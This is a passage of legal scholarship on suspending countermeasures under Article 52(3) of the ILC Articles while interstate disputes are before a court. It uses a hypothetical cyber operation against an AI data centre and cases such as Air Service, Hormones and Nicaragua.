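Biden's call was specific and reached the right government, but it is less clearly a legal demand. Biden did not accuse Russia of running the attacks, so Russia's breach would have been a failure to stop them, and American officials spoke publicly more of norms and responsibility than of a binding duty. The promise of "any necessary action" also sounds like a State reserving its rights. Biden's June remark about responding with cyber means is closer to a conditional decision, but he made it before the Kaseya attack. The expert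 talks, however, were a real channel for negotiation.

The October disruption was not disguised as an accident, and a member of REvil told other criminals online that someone had compromised the group's server. Russia could therefore connect the disruption with the American warnings even before the press named a likely perpetrator. We don't know whether this influenced Moscow, because the arrests came three months later, after continuing talks and during a crisis over Ukraine. The operation may not have needed to be justified as a countermeasure. If the servers were outside Russia, or if disrupting them breached no obligation to Russia, the United States did not owe Russia a demand or notice.

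## Suspension while a court or tribunal has the case

In the hospital story, State A withdrew its AI agents and agreed to pay, and State B restored the Lindholm data centre the same afternoon. Suppose instead that A withdraws the agents on 23 March but disputes B's bill for restoring the patient records, and takes the dispute to a court whose rulings bind both States. A may still owe reparation, so Article 53 does not yet require B to end its disruption of the data centre permanently. But Article 52(3) requires B to suspend the disruption while the court has the case.

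### The two conditions and the exception

B must suspend its countermeasure only if the wrongful act has ceased *and* the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both States. If A had stopped the agents but the dispute was not before such a court, B could keep Lindholm offline until A paid, as long as that remained proportionate. B could also keep it offline if A went to court while its agents were still locking records. The duty therefore matters mainly when two States are arguing about reparation for a wrongful act that has ended.

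Either State can bring the case, so a wrongdoer can free itself from countermeasures by ending its wrongful act and filing suit. The Commission intended this. According to its commentary, reprinted in *Countermeasures*, a court's own procedures should replace self-help as far as possible. If A restarted the agents after filing its case, the first condition would no longer be met and B could resume countermeasures.

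It is unclear how Article 52(3) applies when the countermeasure itself has stopped the wrongful act. While Lindholm is offline, the agents cannot run. A could file its case that evening and argue that both conditions hold, because the article does not require the act to have ceased for any particular reason. On that argument, B would have to switch the machines back on, and the agents could start again. A court would probably want A to remove the agents first, but the commentary does not discuss the point.

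A case is pending only once the court exists and can deal with it. The International Court of Justice is a standing court, so a State can file there at any time. A case before an ad hoc tribunal is not pending until both sides have appointed the arbitrators, which takes time even if they cooperate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a standing tribunal order provisional measures in the meantime.

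The commentary also assumes that the court has jurisdiction and can order provisional measures, but the judges can order them before settling every argument about jurisdiction. Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984, and the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures on 10 May, more than six months before it ruled that it could hear the case.

The Security Council does not count as a court or tribunal, although some of its decisions bind States. The commentary excludes it as a political organ and gives no further reason, but the exclusion makes sense because the Council's members need not decide who is legally right, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. If the Council ordered B to stop, the UN Charter would require B to obey, regardless of Article 52.

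A private lawsuit does not trigger the duty to suspend either. Pan Am asked a Paris administrative court on 18 May 1978 to annul the French refusal, and that case was still undecided when the arbitrators ruled in December. Under Article 52(3), Pan Am's lawsuit would not have obliged the United States to suspend countermeasures. According to the commentary, when a company and the responsible State are already arbitrating the underlying dispute, countermeasures will be justified only in exceptional cases.

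B must suspend its countermeasures "without undue delay", which, according to the commentary, allows a limited tolerance for the necessary arrangements. If engineers need days to restart a large data centre safely, B may take those days, but it may not delay to see how the first hearing goes.

Under Article 52(4), the injured State may take countermeasures again if the responsible State does not carry out the court procedure in good faith. The commentary's examples include refusing to help set up the tribunal, staying away from the hearings, ignoring an interim order and rejecting the final decision. Both leading AI powers have done some of these things. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case in January 1985, after losing the argument over jurisdiction. China took no part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the award in 2016.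 If A did the same, B could take Lindholm offline again. Appearing in court to argue that the judges lack jurisdiction should not count as bad faith.

### The *Air Service* award on pending cases

The rule grew out of the 1978 arbitration over Pan Am's flights. Many jurists thought countermeasures were forbidden while a case was in progress. The arbitrators wrote that this view "deserves sympathy but requires further elaboration" and distinguished two periods in the award, which the United Nations published.

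Until a tribunal can act, the parties are in effect still negotiating, and countermeasures remain available even if both have promised to arbitrate. The arbitrators admitted that this might be regrettable, but they thought it could make governments more willing to accept arbitration clauses, presumably because a State could still respond while its opponent delayed. A State that uses countermeasures in this period must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration, and the arbitrators found that the United States had done so.

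Once the tribunal is in a position to act, the right to start countermeasures disappears to the extent that the tribunal can achieve the same ends through interim measures. If its powers are narrow, part of the right may survive. Article 52(3) turned this sliding scale into a fixed rule:

| | *Air Service* award, 1978 | Article 52(3), 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the wrong have stopped? | Not mentioned | Yes |
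| New countermeasures | Excluded as far as the tribunal can protect the parties | Excluded |
| Existing countermeasures | End if the tribunal so provides | The injured State must suspend them itself |
| Power the tribunal needs | Interim measures, perhaps only recommendations | Authority to bind both States |

Article 52 and the award can lead to opposite results. If A's agents were still attacking hospitals when a tribunal took the case, B could start a countermeasure under Article 52, but under the award it might have to ask the tribunal to order their removal instead. If the agents had already gone, Article 52 would require B to restore Lindholm without waiting for an order, but the award would not.

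Crawford (2000), in *Third report on State responsibility*, argued that the duty to suspend came from the tribunal's remarks and was not simply the Commission's invention. He added that the governments that had commented on the earlier draft had, on the whole, accepted it. A year later Britain, Slovakia and the United States told the Commission that existing law contained no such duty. The award partly supports both sides, because it confirms that a working tribunal limits self-help but leaves existing countermeasures in place until the tribunal decides otherwise.

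### The interim arrangement of July 1978

France and the United States settled the interim arrangements themselves rather than leaving them to the arbitrators. Their agreement of 11 July 1978 required the Civil Aeronautics Board to vacate all four of its orders immediately. In return, Pan Am could make 95 flights in each direction between London and Paris, with the disputed change of aircraft, from 17 July to 10 December, but no more than six a week each way.

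The agreement calls this a strict balance between the American position that Pan Am should be free to change aircraft during the case and the French position that it should not. It does not explain the number. At six flights a week, Pan Am would have made 192 flights between 1 May, when it reopened the route, and 10 December, the arbitrators' deadline, so each government seems to have conceded about half.

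Each side could keep its legal argument and ask the tribunal for further provisional measures. The arbitrators did not meet until 17 November, so without the interim terms Pan Am's flights might have been grounded for most of the case.

The United States gave up more than Article 52(3) would have required. France was still refusing every flight beyond the 95, so the wrong had not fully ceased. Washington also cancelled its orders, although suspending them would have been enough. It lost little by cancelling them, because the Board could still issue new ones.

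A and B could copy the arrangement. B would restore Lindholm on the day they signed, and A would keep the agents off and pay the part of the bill that it accepts. The tribunal could decide the rest, with power to intervene if either side broke the terms.

### The *Hormones* dispute

When B restores Lindholm, it has to trust that the wrong is really over. In a dispute over beef, the European Communities, the EU's forerunner in trade matters, wanted Canada and the United States to show the same trust. The Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the ban. In 1999 it authorised Canada and the United States to retaliate with extra duties on European goods. In 2003 the Communities adopted a new directive, which kept a ban but offered a new scientific justification, and announced that they had complied. Canada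 and the United States disagreed and kept their duties.

The Communities sued, citing Article 52(3) among other arguments. They argued that the retaliation had to stop because the wrongful act had ceased and the dispute was before a body that could bind the parties. In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ILC Articles did not support them. It quoted Article 53, under which countermeasures end once the wrongdoer "has complied with its obligations", and concluded that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has ceased its act by complying fully.

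That answer confuses two rules. Article 53 ends countermeasures permanently, but the Communities had invoked Article 52(3), which suspends them. If a State had to comply fully before it could benefit from Article 52(3), the paragraph would be useless, because Article 53 would already have ended the countermeasures.

The result is easier to defend than the reasoning, because nobody had established that the wrong was over. The Appellate Body said elsewhere in its report that retaliation would lose its effect if a government could end it just by declaring that it had complied. The Appellate Body could not itself determine whether the new directive complied, so the original rulings against the Communities stayed in effect, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

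The case is a weak precedent for B. The WTO had authorised the American and Canadian duties in advance, and its treaty specifies when such duties must end. Nobody authorised B's operation, so B has less reason to expect a court to leave it in place while the dispute continues.

The Appellate Body also held that the retaliating States shared responsibility for ending the duties on time, and had to take an active part in proceedings on whether the duties were still justified. Likewise, if A says that the agents have gone, B should say what would convince it, such as an independent inspection of the machines. Otherwise B could keep Lindholm offline indefinitely by refusing to believe A.

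### Whether sabotage can be paused

#### Interrupted services

An interruption is the easiest operation to suspend, because B can just stop it. B also has to tell A that it has stopped. If A's engineers think the attacker is still active, they may keep the machines off for another week, and the countermeasure would in practice continue.

Crawford distinguished a reversible measure from reversible effects. A State can reopen its airports, but the airline will not recover the revenue it lost while they were closed. Nobody had suggested that a State must compensate everyone who suffers such knock-on losses from a lawful countermeasure. Lindholm's lost customers therefore do not make the interruption irreversible. An interrupted training run can usually continue from a saved copy. If no recent copy exists, weeks of work may be lost, and B ought to consider that risk before it acts.

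#### Dormant access

B may want to restore the service but keep a hidden way back into Lindholm's systems. Article 52(3) calls for suspension, not termination, and the commentary says that countermeasures may resume if the other side acts in bad faith. B could argue that it is only preserving its ability to resume them, as the United States did when it cancelled its orders but kept the Board's power to retaliate.

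The comparison works only if the access is not itself a breach of international law. On the French view of sovereignty, any unauthorised presence in A's computers is a violation, so B would be continuing its countermeasure and would have to leave. On the view that only harmful effects count, dormant access may be lawful, and Article 52(3) would not apply to it. The Danube judgment gives B only limited support, because Czechoslovakia was free to prepare Variant C on the ground that it was building on its own land, whereas B's access is inside A's data centre.

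In practice, A also cannot tell access that B is holding in reserve from access that B is about to use, and a court trying to calm the dispute might well order B to remove it. B would be safer giving up the access and relying on finding another way in if A ignores the court.

#### Corrupted data and models

If B has altered A's training data or a finished model, A's model will go on giving bad answers after the intrusion stops. B could reply that the tampering ended within a night and that only its effects continue. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, an act can indeed be complete even though its effects continue.

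But the reply creates a different problem for B. Article 49(2) limits countermeasures to not performing obligations "for the time being", and Article 49(3) requires a State, as far as possible, to choose measures that let it resume performance. The Commission took the idea from the law of treaties, where a State that suspends a treaty must not do anything that would prevent its revival. If the tampering is a continuing measure, B must undo it. If it was a single finished act with lasting damage, B chose a measure it could never suspend and will have to explain why a temporary interruption would not have worked.

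To undo the damage, B would almost certainly have to disclose it. A needs to know which files B altered, and when, so that it can go back to a clean copy. No text expressly imposes this duty, but it follows from the duty to suspend, because A cannot repair a fault it does not know about. B therefore needs an exact record of what it changed, and must be willing to hand it over even if it reveals something about B's methods. A government that would never hand over such a record should not corrupt data as a countermeasure.

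Even full disclosure may come too late, because A's customers may already have copied the faulty model or relied on its answers. Some of those customers may be in third States to which B owes separate duties.

#### Destroyed chips

Once B has destroyed the chips, it has nothing left to suspend. It can promise not to destroy any more, but A will still suffer the effects throughout the court case. Article 50 would probably bar large-scale destruction anyway, as a use of force. The argument about reversibility therefore matters mostly for smaller operations, such as ruining a few machines.

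Article 49(3) requires B to choose a measure that it can lift, and offering to buy A new chips does not meet that duty. Chips can be replaced, so their loss is less final than the loss of a unique archive, but A may wait months for scarce ones. Crawford wrote in 2000 that irrevocable damage "would" amount to punishment. The final commentary softened this to "could", which leaves room for an operation that breaks a component by accident, but hardly for one designed to break it.

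### A forbidden training run that leaves a model behind

Suppose now that A has accepted a treaty limit on training, a company at Lindholm exceeds it, and B disrupts the training run. A stops the training and goes to court, but the company keeps the model. Whether the wrongful act has ceased depends on what the treaty forbids.

If the treaty forbids only the training, the breach ended when the training run did. B can still ask for restitution as reparation, which would mean deleting the model, but in the meantime it must suspend its countermeasures, even if the company is using the model every day. A treaty that mentions only training would therefore protect a wrongdoer from countermeasures just when its model became useful. If the treaty also forbids possessing or using such a model, the breach continues until the company deletes it, and B may continue its countermeasures.

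A similar difficulty arises if A has only paused the run, because the company may have saved its progress and be able to continue within an hour. Under the wording of the rule, the act has probably ceased for now, and B could resume its countermeasure if the training resumed.

In either case B's best protection is to request provisional measures. The International Court of Justice grants them if the rights claimed are at least plausible and there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. A model fits that test unusually well because nobody can reliably recall it once copies have spread. B could ask the Court to order A to keep the model sealed, prevent any copying and stop further training until judgment. Such an order would protect B better than another week of disruption, which would delay the company but leave the model where it is.

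### Supervising an operation that nobody admits

Article 52(3) binds B even if A has never discovered the operation. B would then have to suspend it secretly, and nobody could check that it had done so. A cannot ask a court to halt the operation if it thinks its pumps are simply faulty.

If A suspects B and B denies everything, a court can still order both States not to interfere with each other's computing systems while the case lasts, without deciding whether either has done so. B could obey such an order without admitting that it had interfered.

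In a dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia, the International Court of Justice ordered protective measures without having to decide whether Australia had bugged Timor-Leste. In December 2013 Australian agents took papers from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was preparing Timor-Leste's arbitration over the alleged bugging. The following March the Court ordered Australia to keep the papers sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

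Such an order is hard to enforce. If Lindholm fails again a month later, A will suspect a violation and B will blame the equipment. The judges could rely on circumstantial evidence, as the Court did in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), where mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield, although Britain had no direct proof. But it is harder to draw inferences from a failed cooling system than from a mine, and judges may not get B's internal records. In the same case, Britain refused to hand over naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it.

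B has a stronger reason to be open if it wants to plead countermeasures, because it cannot justify an operation that it denies. It would have to show the judges what it did, when it stopped, and how it restored the service. Under the 1978 agreement, the tribunal had to send the written pleadings to the International Civil Aviation Organization, but either government could keep documents out of that copy by marking them confidential. The tribunal and the other party still saw them. A court can protect B's secrets from the public in this way, though not easily from A.

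### Which court could hear the case

No court has automatic power over disputes between States. A State can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, but only towards others that have done the same. Iceland did so in February 2026, becoming the 75th State with such a declaration in force (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The United States and China are not among the 75.

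The United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in a 1946 declaration. Nicaragua relied on that declaration when it sued, according to the Court's 1984 judgment on jurisdiction. Washington gave notice of withdrawal in October 1985. The withdrawal took effect on 7 April 1986, according to *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*, an editorial comment from that time. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* records that the People's Republic of China told the UN in December 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's 1946 acceptance. The People's Republic has not made a declaration of its own.

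Many treaties have a clause that sends disputes about the treaty's meaning to the Court. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted more than 80 such agreements to which the United States was a party, and noted that a State cannot escape a case by leaving the treaty after the other side has filed. But both States must have accepted the clause. China has often opted out of such clauses, and both China and the United States have entered reservations to the one in the Genocide Convention. The dispute must also concern the treaty that contains the clause, and none of these agreements limits AI training.

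The WTO can hear trade complaints between China and the United States, such as the one China brought in 2022 against American controls on chip exports. It could not judge the sabotage of a data centre as such, and its panels cannot order provisional measures.

Other countries with large AI industries are easier to bring to court. The United Nations lists Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Japan among the States that have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, although their declarations contain exceptions. Canada's, renewed in August 2023, excludes claims unless the other State gave written notice at least six months before suing. Several governments also refuse to be sued by a State that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than a year earlier. A wrongdoer therefore could not always avoid countermeasures by accepting jurisdiction and immediately filing a case.

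A dispute between the United States and China would rarely meet the second condition of Article 52(3) unless the two States agreed on a tribunal for it. Without a tribunal, the injured State could continue its countermeasures after the wrong had stopped, until it obtained reparation, subject only to the other limits, such as proportionality.

France and the United States signed an arbitration agreement 68 days after the first American offer to arbitrate. The agreement named all three arbitrators, so the two governments did not have to spend further months choosing them. Washington and Beijing could do the same, or set up a standing tribunal in an AI treaty before any dispute arose.
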